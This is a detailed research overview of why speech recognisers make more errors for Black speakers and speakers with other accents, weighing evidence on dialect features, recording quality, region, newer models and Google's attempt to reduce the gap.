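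- "name" without the plural "-s"
- "done" before "changed", which marks the action as completed

The sentence has 13 words, so its dialect density is 5/13, or 0.38, more than three times the average of 0.11. Two other linguists each rescored ten of the snippets, and their scores correlated at 0.92 and 0.74 with the first linguist's.

Snippets with a higher density of dialect features had more errors. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (Chang, Chou and colleagues, 2024) gives the correlation as 0.74 for the commercial systems. Chang, Chou and colleagues also ran four research models on the same 150 snippets and found weaker correlations, between 0.44 and 0.61.

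Density may also help explain why the systems made more errors on Black men than on Black women, since it averaged 0.13 in the men's snippets and 0.096 in the women's. But with only 52 snippets of men and 98 of women, the difference is about one and a half standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

The measure gives a dropped consonant the same weight as a missing verb, and it mostly reflects pronunciation. The average coded snippet had 47 words, with 3.5 pronunciation features and 0.5 grammatical ones. The link between density and errors is therefore good evidence that dialect matters, but it doesn't show which parts of the dialect cause the errors. Koenecke and colleagues also had too few speakers at each site to tell whether people in Rochester generally use less AAE or just the 13 in the sample do.

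### Sound or wording

Koenecke and colleagues also investigated whether the acoustic models or the language models caused the disparity. They checked the language models first, found no problem, and then examined the acoustics.

The researchers first checked whether Black speakers used more words that were missing from the systems' vocabularies, since the systems would inevitably get those words wrong. The companies don't publish their word lists, so the team reconstructed a partial list for each system from all the different words in its output. The list for Google's system had 8,852 words and covered at least 98.7% of the words that Black speakers said and 98.6% of those that white speakers said. The other systems' lists gave similar results. Missing words could account for one or two percentage points of either group's error rate, but not for the gap between the groups.

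Next they examined how predictable the sentences were. The usual measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of words that a language model treats as plausible continuations at each point. For a transcript of N words x₁ to x_N,

perplexity = exp( −(1 / (N − 1)) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ), summed from i = 2 to N

If the model gives the second to fifth words of a five-word phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/10, 1/50 and 1/10, their product is 1/10,000. The fourth root of 10,000 is 10, so the perplexity is 10, the same as if the model had been choosing among ten equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the words better.

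The team couldn't get at the companies' own language models, so it used three public ones that it expected to behave similarly. All three predicted the Black speakers' words better:

| Language model | Perplexity, Black speakers | Perplexity, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | 115 | 153 |
| GPT | 52 | 68 |
| GPT-2 | 45 | 55 |

The lower average perplexity of the Black speakers' snippets suggests that they should have been easier to transcribe, but AAE grammar can still raise perplexity wherever it occurs. The averages come from different conversations, and the Black speakers used fewer different words (5,651 against 6,280), which in itself makes the next word easier to guess. Koenecke and colleagues found that AAE grammar did raise perplexity when they took five sentences in which the speaker had left out a form of "be" and put it back in. Under GPT-2, "he a pastor" had a perplexity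 of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor". Restoring the verb lowered the perplexity of "where they from" from 570 to 20, but that of "we able to fight for the cause" only from 54 to 51.

The strongest part of the argument is a comparison of identical words. The team found 206 pairs of phrases, each five to eight words long, that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age had both said. One was "and then a lot of the". When two people say the same words, a language model working on the text alone gives both phrases the same probability. If the recogniser still makes more errors for one of them, the difference must start in the sound. These were the error rates:

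| System | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

On average, the WER was again about twice as high for Black speakers, although for Google it was closer to one and a half times as high. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the acoustic models were mainly responsible for the gap, probably because the companies had trained them on too little speech from Black people.

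The comparison shows that pronunciation, rhythm and other properties of the sound are enough to produce a large gap. It can't rule out an effect of grammar, because it included only phrases said by both a Black and a white speaker. White speakers rarely say "he a pastor", so the method excludes most of the sentences in which AAE grammar could cause errors. The gap was also smaller in absolute terms for these phrases, at about 10 percentage points compared with 16 for the full snippets. Grammar may explain some of that difference, though the systems also made fewer errors on the short phrases for both groups.

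Martin and Tang (2020), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested grammar directly. AAE speakers can use an unchanging "be" for things that happen regularly, so "I be in my office by 7:30" means the speaker is usually there by then. This habitual "be" sounds like any other "be", so it is a useful test of how well recognisers handle the grammar. Martin and Tang found 376 examples in CORAAL, along with 2,974 examples of other uses of "be", as in "he wanted to be a lawyer". When they gave the systems one utterance at a time, Google's recognised 72% of the ordinary uses correctly and 33% of the habitual ones. For DeepSpeech, an open-source system, the figures were 39% and 8%.

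The difference remained after Martin and Tang allowed for background noise, speed of speech and errors in the surrounding words. Errors were also more common in the words around a habitual "be". In Google's transcripts, the WER was 55% for the words before a habitual "be" and 37% for those before an ordinary one. Because all the sentences compared came from Black speakers, differences between Black and white voices can't explain these results.

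Leaving out "is" or "are" can also raise error rates considerably. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) tested five open systems on 10,036 utterances from CORAAL, looking at this omission and at a pronunciation feature, the shortening of "test" to "tes". In utterances without the pronunciation feature, leaving out the verb raised the WER by between 9.7 and 13.6 percentage points. The pronunciation feature made the systems more likely to get the shortened word wrong but raised the WER of the whole utterance by 3.2 points at most, and in four of the five systems the rise disappeared when each utterance counted only once.

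Part of the effect of the missing verb may come from recognisers inserting it. CORAAL's transcribers wrote down the grammar as they heard it, so "he's a pastor" counts as an error if the speaker said "he a pastor". In a ten-word utterance, one such change adds 10 points to the WER without altering the meaning much. Mojarad and Tang didn't examine what the systems wrote where the verb was missing. They did find that other words in the same utterances were more likely to be wrong, so the missing verb probably leads to errors beyond an added "is".

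These results don't overturn the comparison of identical phrases. Grammatical features made up only an eighth of the AAE features in the snippets that Koenecke and colleagues coded, so they could cause many errors in the sentences where they occur and still contribute less to the overall gap than pronunciation does. But the claim that grammar played no real part goes further than the evidence. The balance could also vary between podcasts, since some hosts with AAE pronunciation may use very little of its grammar.

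### Region, recording and date

All of the white speakers in the 2019 test lived in California, and all of the Black speakers lived in the eastern United States. Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap could therefore be regional, but they give two reasons to doubt that most of it is. Errors rose with dialect density among the Black speakers, and error rates were similar in urban Sacramento and rural Humboldt County.

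They hoped someone would compare Black and white speakers from the same region. Scott and colleagues did this in the Pacific Northwest with four commercial systems in 2022, and found an average WER of 20% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers. Each group had only four speakers, who read words from a list, so the smaller gap isn't a reliable estimate of the difference between Black and white speakers from the same region.

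Interviewers in Princeville also used different equipment, recording on cassette in 2004, while those at the other four sites used digital devices between 2014 and 2017. The team thought this unlikely to affect its main results, but other researchers have since questioned whether recording quality accounts for some of the gap. Princeville also had the highest dialect density, so its high error rate could reflect the cassettes, the dialect or both. Cassettes can't explain the median error rate of 31% in Washington, because the recordings there were digital.

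The results are also old, since the tests were run in late May and early June 2019, according to The New York Times (2020) in *There Is a Racial Divide in Speech-Recognition Systems, Researchers Say*. Google told the newspaper that it had been working on variations in speech for several years, Amazon pointed to a web page about its continual improvements, Apple and Microsoft declined to comment, and IBM did not reply. All five companies have had years to change their software since then, but *Connecting the Dots* (2026), which evaluated 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, found that the gap between mainstream US English and minority accents was not reliably shrinking.

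The 2019 test covered only the versions that the companies offered to outside developers. The team paid to use four of them online and built its own iPhone app to test Apple's. It couldn't find out whether Siri or Alexa used the same technology, because the companies don't disclose this. The 45% error rate for Apple's developer tool in 2019 therefore can't be used to estimate the accuracy of Apple's current podcast transcripts.

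## Recording quality, region and pronunciation as explanations of the racial gap

The higher error rates for Black speakers could come from how they speak, where they live or the equipment used to record them. Poor recordings probably exaggerate the gap in the most widely used collection of African American speech, especially for one town. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because researchers still find a gap when they adjust for noise or use recordings of consistent quality. Region seems to matter less than race. Pronunciation and grammar both cause errors, but nobody has established how much of the gap each accounts for.

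### Cassettes and a documentary

Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, raised the most serious objection to attributing the gap to dialect. CORAAL, which supplied all the Black speakers in the 2019 test of five commercial systems, combines interviews that several projects recorded with different equipment. If the sites with the most AAE also have the worst audio, a high WER could reflect recording quality rather than dialect. The researchers call this problem "confounding by provenance".

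The team tested the idea using *This Side of the River*, a documentary about Princeville that includes professionally recorded interviews with Black residents of the town. They ran a large version of Whisper on 316 utterances from the film and on utterances from CORAAL's Princeville cassettes. The WER was 29.3% for the film and 56% for the cassettes.

A difference of 27 percentage points between people from the same town suggests that the cassettes caused many of the errors. But editing and speaking style may also explain part of the difference, because film editors choose passages that an audience can follow and people may speak more carefully on camera. Li and colleagues did not match the two sets of speakers by age or by how much AAE they used, and they say that future studies should examine speaking style. They also had no white speakers, so their result can't show how much of the racial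 gap comes from recording quality. The film's 29.3% error rate is still high for professional audio, and slightly above Whisper's 25% to 27% on CORAAL's two sites in Georgia.

The 56% also depends on how the team cut up the audio. When it gave Whisper whole interviews, including the interviewers' speech, the WER for Princeville was 33%:

| Site | Recording | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Princeville | cassette | 33% |
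| Lower East Side, New York | digital, no separate microphone for the interviewee | 27% |
| Washington, DC, 1968–69 | reel-to-reel tape | 22% |
| Atlanta | digital | 21% |
| Washington, DC, 2015–17 | digital | 20% |
| Valdosta, Georgia | digital | 19% |
| Rochester | digital | 14% |

(One sentence in the paper lists the sites in the wrong order and so gives Princeville's 33% to Rochester. The table follows the next sentence, which gives it to Princeville.)

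Short clips may be harder because they give a recogniser little context. In *Voice of India* (2026), a test of recognisers on Indian speech, Amazon's system had a WER of 10.5% on clips longer than five seconds and 18.7% on clips shorter than two. Podcast platforms transcribe whole episodes, so the figures for whole interviews are a better estimate of the error rate a podcaster would get.

In those figures, tape alone doesn't seem to raise the WER much. The WER for the Washington tapes from the 1960s was only two points higher than for the digital recordings made there about half a century later, although the city's speech may also have changed. The New York digital recordings made without a separate microphone had more errors than the old tapes, so microphone position may matter more than the type of machine. On short clips, however, Whisper did much worse on the old Washington tapes than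 on most of the digital recordings.

Princeville's wording is unusual too. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on each site's human transcripts and measured how well it predicted the other sites' transcripts, letter by letter. Princeville's were the hardest to predict on average. Bad audio is unlikely to be the cause, since the models worked from human transcripts. Some of the speech recognition errors for Princeville may therefore come from the speakers' wording.

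The team also fine-tuned Whisper by training it further on part of CORAAL. Its average WER on the rest of CORAAL fell from 34% to 27%, but its WER on the documentary rose from 29.3% to 82.1%. If the model had learned AAE in general, it should have improved at transcribing Princeville residents in the film. It may instead have learned something specific to the CORAAL interviews, such as their sound or the transcribers' habits, but the team didn't identify the cause.

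### Adjusting for noise

Audio quality can greatly affect even recent systems. *Voice of India* divided its recordings into four groups by quality. Between the best and worst groups, the WER of ElevenLabs' recogniser rose from 15.3% to 25.2%, and that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 13.4% to 23.4%. Audio quality could therefore produce a racial gap of roughly 10 points if nearly all the recordings of white speakers were in the best group and nearly all those of Black speakers were in the worst. The gap in the 2019 test was larger, at 16 points.

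Chang and colleagues compared Black speakers from CORAAL with white speakers from the Nationwide Speech Project, which recorded young adults in a sound-insulated booth. They used two programs to rate the audio quality from 1 to 5. The Black speakers' clips averaged 3.45 on the first program and the white speakers' clips 3.66. On the second, the averages were 2.29 and 3.00. The team matched the clips by age, gender and length, but not by audio quality. Four research models had an average WER of 44% for the Black speakers and 32% for the white speakers, and the booth may account for some of that difference.

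*Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) reports a statistical adjustment for noise in Fair-Speech, a collection of recordings labeled with speakers' ethnicity. The researchers estimated how much louder the speech was than the background in each recording, used this signal-to-noise ratio to predict WER, and subtracted the prediction from the measured WER. The remaining errors still differed by ethnicity in all 34 combinations of model and numerical precision. The disparity was 15% larger on average after the adjustment, so noise seems to have hidden part of the gap rather than created it.

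This is good evidence against background noise as the explanation, but the ratio doesn't measure echo or distortion, so a muffled cassette recording could count as clean. Other researchers have matched recordings by background noise, as in the study of a tutoring tool, or dropped the noisiest ones. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes dropping every recording with a signal-to-noise ratio below 10 decibels.

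The cause of transcription errors makes little difference to a podcaster whose show is scored on its transcript. If Black hosts tended to have cheaper microphones, their transcripts would contain more errors even if dialect had no effect.

### One region, one list of words

Chang and colleagues' white speakers came from six dialect regions of the United States. The models' error rates differed by at most 7 points between those regions and by at most 6.2 points between the three CORAAL sites. The average gap between the Black and white speakers was 12.5 points, so region is unlikely to explain all of it.

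Scott and colleagues removed most of the regional difference by testing only speakers from Washington State. Besides the Black and white speakers, they included Mexican Americans, whom they call ChicanX, and members of the Yakama, a Native American people. The recordings were of consistently high quality, and everyone read words from the same list. These were the error rates in 2022:

| Speakers | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM | Average |
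|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| White | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| ChicanX | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Yakama | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% | 21% |

The gap between Black and white speakers ranged from 10 points for Apple and Google to zero for IBM. These figures are rough because each group had only four speakers, but they show that a gap can appear without cassette recordings or a comparison of speakers from distant states, and that it isn't confined to Black speakers.

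To examine pronunciation, the team calculated a phonetic error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra sounds instead of words. They looked up the standard pronunciation of every word in a recogniser's output and compared it with the sounds the speaker had made, which linguists had already written down. If someone says only "test", pronouncing all four sounds, and the recogniser outputs "tess", the WER is 100% because the only word is wrong, but the phonetic error rate is 25% because one of the four sounds is missing.

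The phonetic error rates were between 42% and 54% lower than the word error rates. Scott and colleagues conclude that the recognisers' handling of sound is the main source of bias. The drop is weak evidence for this, because any measure that counts near misses as partly correct will give a lower error rate, whatever caused the misses. Speakers also said each word in the same sentence, "write ___ today", so AAE grammar could not have caused errors.

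The team focused on two vowel features. The first is using different vowels in "cot" and "caught", which some speakers pronounce the same. A recogniser tuned to the shared vowel may output "cot" when someone says "caught". The second is using the same vowel in "pin" and "pen". In Google's transcripts, the distinct "caught" vowel coincided with five errors for Black speakers and one for white speakers. The shared "pin" and "pen" vowel coincided with four errors for Black speakers and one for white speakers.

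These counts are far too small to explain the gap. Google's system made 2,075 errors on the Black speakers, and at most 11 of them coincided with either vowel feature or with a shortened consonant cluster, as in "tes" for "test". *Uneven success* (Wassink, Gansen and Bartholomew, 2022), an earlier test of Microsoft's recogniser on speakers from the same region, attributed 20% of errors to pronunciation features that vary between social groups, so even by that estimate most errors had some other source.

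### Shortened consonants

*Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2025) avoided mixing sites by using only the Washington interviews from the late 1960s. The researchers tested wav2vec 2.0, a research model from Meta. WER was about 3 points higher for utterances in which a speaker shortened a word like "test", and 3 to 4 points higher for those with "-in" for "-ing". The effects remained when the researchers added a language model trained on transcripts of the same interviews, so modeling the speakers' wording was not enough to overcome the effects of pronunciation.

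The effect of shortening could be larger than these estimates. Mojarad and Tang used a program to label which words the speakers had shortened, and the distinction is hard to hear. In their later study of missing verbs, they compared the program's labels for 2,714 words with those of two people. The program's labels matched one person's on 64% of the words and the other's on 41%, while the two people agreed on 60%. When many words are mislabeled, each group contains both pronunciations, and the difference between the groups tends to look smaller than it is.

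Scoring rules can have the opposite effect. From a first look at the transcripts, Mojarad and Tang suggest that wav2vec 2.0 often spells a shortened word as the speaker said it. CORAAL's transcribers used standard spelling, so "tes" counts as an error even though the model captured the sound.

A third study, Mojarad and Tang's *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026), examined what recognisers retain about the missing consonant. It used probing, which means training a simple classifier on the numbers inside a model to find out what information they contain. The data were 6,760 words from Washington and Detroit. The classifiers could tell shortened words from full ones about 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

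The second test used words ending in "nt" or "nd". The researchers trained a classifier on shortened words, in which the speaker had dropped the final consonant, using only the part of each model's output that corresponded to the "n". They then tested whether it could tell full "nt" endings from full "nd" endings. Its accuracy peaked at about 93% for wav2vec 2.0 and 95% for Whisper, which suggests that the models had kept information about the dropped consonant. Some errors on shortened words may therefore arise when the model turns its internal representation into text, rather than from missing information.

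That conclusion is tentative. The researchers gave the models whole utterances, and the same words could occur in both training and testing, although the speakers differed. The classifier may therefore have recognised familiar words instead of traces of a "t" or "d". The researchers also didn't check whether the recognisers transcribed these words correctly.

### Grammar and rhythm

Recording quality is unlikely to explain the results for habitual "be", because Martin and Tang accounted for background noise. They also tested whether more context would help, by giving the recognisers everything a person said before someone else spoke. Google's accuracy rose from 72% to 77% on ordinary "be" but fell from 33% to 29% on habitual "be". A language model trained on few examples of the construction could produce this pattern, because extra context would make it more likely to output a mainstream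 sentence such as "I'll be in my office". The open-source system DeepSpeech fits this explanation less well, since context improved its accuracy from 39% to 49% on ordinary "be" and from 8% to 15% on habitual "be".

The objection is stronger against the finding that a missing "is" or "are" raises WER by 10 to 14 points. Mojarad and Tang acknowledge that utterances with and without the verb came from different mixtures of CORAAL sites, and their statistical models did not adjust for this. Some of the increase may therefore come from the recordings. In a separate set of utterances that also contained words like "test", the increase was only 3 to 9 points. The researchers found no sign in that set that a missing verb and a shortened consonant increased each other's effects.

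Rhythm is a weaker candidate for explaining the gap. In *Exploring Sources of Racial Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Lai and Holliday (2023) had 20 Black teenagers who spoke AAE and 19 white adults read the same paragraph. They transcribed the readings with Deepgram, a commercial recogniser, and its WER was about 8 points higher for the Black speakers. They then measured how much each speaker's vowels varied in length, adjusting for speaking rate.

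Phrases with more variable vowels had more errors among the Black speakers but fewer among the white speakers. But the Black speakers' vowels varied less on average, so the pattern within their group predicts fewer errors for them. The average difference in rhythm therefore can't explain the gap, although the recogniser may be less accurate with variable vowels in AAE. Age and equipment could also have affected the comparison, because the researchers recorded the teenagers at school and the adults over the internet.

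### How often each feature occurs

Synthetic speech is one way to isolate the effect of the voice. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) describes a test in which a text-to-speech system reads the same 120 texts in 24 voices that differ in gender, age and accent, with no microphone involved. But an artificial accent may lack the features that cause errors in real speech, and using the same texts for every voice rules out any comparison of grammar.

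To compare how much grammar and pronunciation contribute to the racial gap, researchers would also need to know how often each feature occurs. Suppose a missing verb adds 12 points to an utterance's WER but occurs in one utterance in 20, while a shortened consonant adds 2 points and occurs in half of them. For utterances of similar length, the missing verb would add 0.6 points to the overall WER and the shortened consonant would add 1 point. Mojarad and Tang couldn't make this calculation from their sample because they selected only utterances in which at least one of the two features could occur.

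## Whether newer systems have closed the gaps

Speech recognisers have improved greatly since 2019, but the gaps between groups have not closed. All nine open models in a 2026 test made more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers, with differences from 0.8 to 15 percentage points. The longest comparison over time covers accents rather than race or gender, and found a reliable decline in the gap on only two of eight sets of recordings. There are hardly any recent figures by race for the commercial services.

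### Sixteen systems and the accents they transcribe worst

Developers often hope that larger models trained on more speech will eventually work well for everyone. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested this in *Connecting the Dots* by running 16 recognisers, released between October 2021 and November 2025, on eight sets of recordings that none of the developers had used in their own evaluations. The recognisers included three versions of Whisper, Google's Chirp 3 and models from Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Alibaba.

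Most of the accents were from people who had learned English as a second language, and one set covered regional accents of Britain and Ireland. The study did not include AAE or report results by race or gender. It provides evidence about whether progress reaches speakers outside the mainstream, but it does not measure the racial gap.

For each set of recordings, the team found the accent with the highest WER on average across the systems. It then calculated, for each system,

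gap = WER for that accent − WER for the standard accent

The standard accent was mainstream US English in seven sets and standard southern British English in the other. A system with a WER of 30% for Vietnamese-accented speakers and 4% for Americans would have a gap of 26 points. Because the formula uses the worst-served accent, the gap for a typical accent is smaller. The formula also uses that same accent for every system, so it can miss a new system's high error rate on a different one.

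The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish speakers compared with southern English ones, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented readings from *The Little Prince*. The team correlated each system's release date with its gap and found that the gap shrank reliably on two sets, with correlations of −0.75 and −0.60. On the first, the British and Irish set, however, the gap grew again with each of the last three releases and ended at about its average for the whole period. On the second, the system that did best on Vietnamese accents still had a gap of 10 points.

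The other six sets showed no reliable decline, but the test could have missed a moderate one, because with 16 systems a correlation has to be roughly 0.5 or stronger to be statistically significant. One of the six is also very small, with only 22 samples of unscripted speech. Its only American speaker is one of the researchers, who recorded a single sample for comparison.

The team also looked at how much worse a later system could be than an earlier one. The largest setback was for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, for whom Meta's MMS of 2023 did 65 points worse than a 2022 version of Whisper. MMS was a separate system built to cover more than a thousand languages, rather than an upgrade to Whisper, but someone who chose it because it was newer could have gotten far worse transcripts. When later systems did worse, the average setback was larger for the worst-served accent than for the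 standard one on all eight sets, and the difference was statistically significant on six.

A good average score can hide such failures. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, a 2025 model, had an error rate of about 5% on a public leaderboard. When a Nkore speaker read "the salt shaker is empty", the model transcribed this as "the sword sheikah is empty", although the first version of Whisper had got it right.

Metzger and colleagues blame the tests that developers choose. The developers' technical reports contain 61 evaluations on English datasets, and only 12 used a dataset that considers accent diversity. Mainstream US English was always included. This count doesn't measure attention to African American English, however, because the 12 don't include OpenAI's test of Whisper on CORAAL, the collection of African American interviews.

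### Black and white speakers on recent open models

The best recent figures by race come from Ginjala and colleagues, who used about 26,500 recordings from Fair-Speech, Meta's collection of people in the United States reading the same set of prompts. These were the error rates for Black and white speakers:

| Model | White | Black | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 (no language model) | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 | 1.6 |
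| Whisper, small | 10.5% | 18.6% | 8.1 | 1.8 |
| Whisper, medium | 9.8% | 12.4% | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Whisper, large | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B (LLM) | 3.0% | 11.0% | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (LLM) | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B (LLM) | 4.9% | 11.7% | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Granite-Speech-2B (LLM) | 10.0% | 13.4% | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Granite-Speech-8B (LLM) | 7.6% | 12.1% | 4.5 | 1.6 |

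Black speakers had the highest error rate of the seven ethnic groups with every model. The difference from white speakers was statistically significant for all but the large Whisper model. However, the calculation treated each recording as independent, which understates the uncertainty if some people made several recordings.

From wav2vec 2.0 to Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the gap between Black and white speakers shrank in absolute terms but grew in relative terms. Wav2vec 2.0 made 416 errors per 1,000 words for Black speakers and 263 for white speakers, a difference of 153. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B made 85 and 28, a difference of 57. The ratio between the two groups' error rates nearly doubled, from 1.6 to 3.0, because errors fell by 80% for Black speakers and by 89% for white speakers.

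The gap in points matters more to someone who counts words in transcripts, since it gives the number of extra wrong words. The ratio shows which group's error rate has fallen more in proportion to where it started.

Neither measure shows whether the transcripts are accurate. The large Whisper had the smallest gap mainly because its error rate for white speakers was more than three times that of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. Qwen also transcribed Black speakers more accurately, despite its wider gap. Poor audio can make a system look fairer in the same way. When Ginjala and colleagues blanked out 30% of each recording, the ratio between the worst-served and best-served groups fell for all nine models, because the transcripts became bad for every group.

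Ginjala and colleagues conclude that adding an LLM does not widen racial gaps. They base this on comparing the worst-served of the seven groups with the best-served, which for Whisper was Asian speakers, not white speakers. Comparing only Black and white speakers gives a less reassuring result, with a ratio between 1.1 and 1.8 for the three Whisper models and between 1.3 and 3.7 for the five with an LLM. The models also differ in their training data, so these figures can't show whether the LLMs are responsible.

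LLMs could cause problems in recognizing AAE because their training text may contain little of it. Mojarad and Tang cite an estimate that AAE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open text collections used to train language models. Common "quality" filters also remove AAE more often than mainstream English. Fair-Speech is a poor test of whether LLMs cause such problems, because its speakers read prompts.

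Mojarad and Tang's results, from interviews with Black speakers, suggest that general improvement doesn't remove the problems with dialect. Larger or better-trained versions of the same model had lower error rates overall, but they were not consistently better at transcribing speech with a missing "is" or "are", or with a shortened consonant. The study had no white comparison group, so it could not show whether the racial gap had changed.

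The gap between women and men also depends on the recordings. On Fair-Speech, all nine models made more errors for men, and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a WER of 6.8% for men and 3.1% for women. On Common Voice, where people read varied sentences, its WER was 8.0% for both. Ginjala and colleagues think Fair-Speech's shared prompts reveal differences in sound that varied sentences hide. The figures aren't adjusted for ethnicity, so differences in the ethnic mix of the men and women could also contribute.

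Secondhand accounts of the gender results are not always reliable. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) reports that a study of standard American English, AAE, Chicano English and Spanglish found that speech recognition performed worst for women who spoke minority dialects. But when Harris and colleagues tested podcasts in those four varieties, error rates were higher for men than for women in all three minority dialects.

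The latest comparison of Black and white speakers on commercial services appears to be from 2022, by Scott and colleagues. They found an average gap of 5 points, or a ratio of 1.3, but their sample was too small to show whether the gap had shrunk since the 2019 test of five companies' systems.

### Chat models that listen and speak

Some chat models now accept speech, so a platform could ask one to judge a podcast from its audio, without a transcript. This might not remove the disparities, because the model could still understand some voices less well than others.

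*When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, from September 2026, includes an audit of two closed models, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live. Outsiders can't inspect how these models represent a voice, so the researchers tested their answers. They played each model 120 short texts in 24 voices and four speaking styles, 11,520 recordings in all, with a comprehension question about each text. These were the shares of correct answers:

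| Accent | gpt-realtime-2 | gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin | 88.1% | 89.8% |

Both models gave wrong answers 1.9 times as often for the Mandarin accent as for the American one. The researchers note that this matches the racial ratio for commercial recognisers. The match means little, because the first ratio compares wrong answers between accents and the second compares wrong words between races. None of the 24 voices represented AAE, so the audit has no result on race.

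Accuracy also differed between age groups, by 3.2 points for OpenAI's model and 2.5 for Google's. Both models recognised the style of speech, such as cheerful or angry, more accurately in female voices, by 6.2 and 5.1 points respectively. Errors in recognising style could matter to anyone who uses a model to judge how lively a host sounds.

All of the voices came from a Google text-to-speech system, so the accents may differ from those of real speakers. The quality checks may also have made the test too easy. The researchers regenerated any recording for which a recogniser's transcript differed from the text by more than 5%, which could have removed some of the speech that was hardest to understand.

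OpenAI's model also has a gap, so the problem is not just a Google model handling Google's voices oddly. The researchers checked their synthetic results against real speech for open models and found similar patterns, but they did not run this check for the two closed models.

### Text that nobody spoke

A recogniser that has learned to predict likely text can output a fluent sentence that the speaker never said, an error researchers call hallucination. Ginjala and colleagues report that *Careless Whisper*, a 2024 study by Koenecke and others, found invented text in about 1% of Whisper's outputs and classed 38% of those cases as harmful.

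Invented text is hard to spot because it reads well. When an Indian-accented speaker read "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", the large Whisper model transcribed it as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". Older kinds of error are often easier to notice. MMS transcribed a Vietnamese-accented speaker's "without a doubt" as "wit dou a doubt", which a reader would recognize as an error. A program that scores transcripts automatically could treat Whisper's invented sentence as ordinary speech.

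There is little direct evidence about whom this affects. Ginjala and colleagues give a rough indication by counting the extra words each model inserted. For every 100 words spoken, the small Whisper model added 3.4 for Black speakers and 0.8 for white speakers, while the large version added 1.3 and 0.6. However, both Granite models added more words for white speakers.

Many extra words are harmless, such as an added "the". The team sorted the 495 words that the large Whisper model added to transcripts of Indian-accented recordings. About 48% were such function words, 43% came from phrases the model repeated in a loop, and 9% were invented content. A few loops can distort the average for a whole group. The WER for these recordings was 19.0%, with a margin of error from 9.5% to 43.5%.

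Silence can trigger the problem. When the team inserted silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length at a random point, the small Whisper's WER roughly quadrupled for African accents but barely changed for Canadian accents. There were only 51 African-accented recordings, so a few loops may account for much of the rise. With three times as much silence, the effect on African accents mostly disappeared.

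The large Whisper model responded differently. With added silence equal to three quarters of each recording's length, its WER rose from 7.7% to 30.4% for speakers from England but fell from 19.2% to 14.5% for Indian-accented speakers. The groups affected by invented text can therefore vary with the model and the recording. Podcasts contain pauses, so an error rate measured on clean, continuous speech may not reflect these errors.

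### What developers have changed and disclosed

Google has published one of the more detailed attempts to reduce errors for AAE, *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English with Audio Classification* (Garg, Huo and colleagues, 2023). The company had little transcribed AAE speech to use for training. Only 5% of its existing transcribed voice searches came from southern states, and a classifier labelled 2% of those as AAE.

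The team had trained this classifier on CORAAL, YouTube and Common Voice to tell AAE from other English. It then used the classifier to select about 8.4 million recordings that sounded like AAE from a much larger collection of untranscribed voice searches from the South and the 70 largest metropolitan areas. A larger recogniser transcribed them, so the team didn't have to pay people to do it. The team then trained its smaller recogniser further on these recordings and transcripts.

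On test recordings from the South, the WER for AAE fell from 6.5% to 6.0%. The WER for mainstream English stayed at 5.2%. The team measured disparity as the gap divided by the mainstream error rate:

before: (6.5 − 5.2) / 5.2 = 25%

after: (6.0 − 5.2) / 5.2 = 15.4%

Garg and colleagues report a 38.9% cut in the disparity between African American English (AAE) and mainstream English (38.5% in their abstract), but the absolute change was small. The gap in word error rate shrank from 1.3 percentage points to 0.8, and AAE speakers got one fewer error in every 200 words. On recordings from the large metropolitan areas, the disparity fell by only 15%, and the word error rate for mainstream English rose slightly.

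One of the team's experiments shows why a disparity figure should be reported with the error rates. When the researchers used only the southern recordings for the extra training, the disparity fell further, to 10.9%. But both groups had more errors than with the full selection, with a WER of 6.1% for AAE and 5.5% for mainstream English. The disparity fell because the error rate rose proportionally more for mainstream speakers.

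The improvement was partly in how the recogniser handled sound. On two- and three-word phrases found in both groups' recordings, the WER for AAE fell from 2.1% to 1.8%. The recogniser had transcribed one speaker's "car" as "cough", but transcribed it correctly after the extra training.

These results may not apply to all AAE speakers. The classifier selected both the training and test recordings, so the test leaves out people whose AAE it failed to detect. Garg and colleagues recommend testing on recordings that the classifier did not choose. Voice searches are also much shorter than podcasts. The team does not say whether Google put the retrained recogniser into a product.

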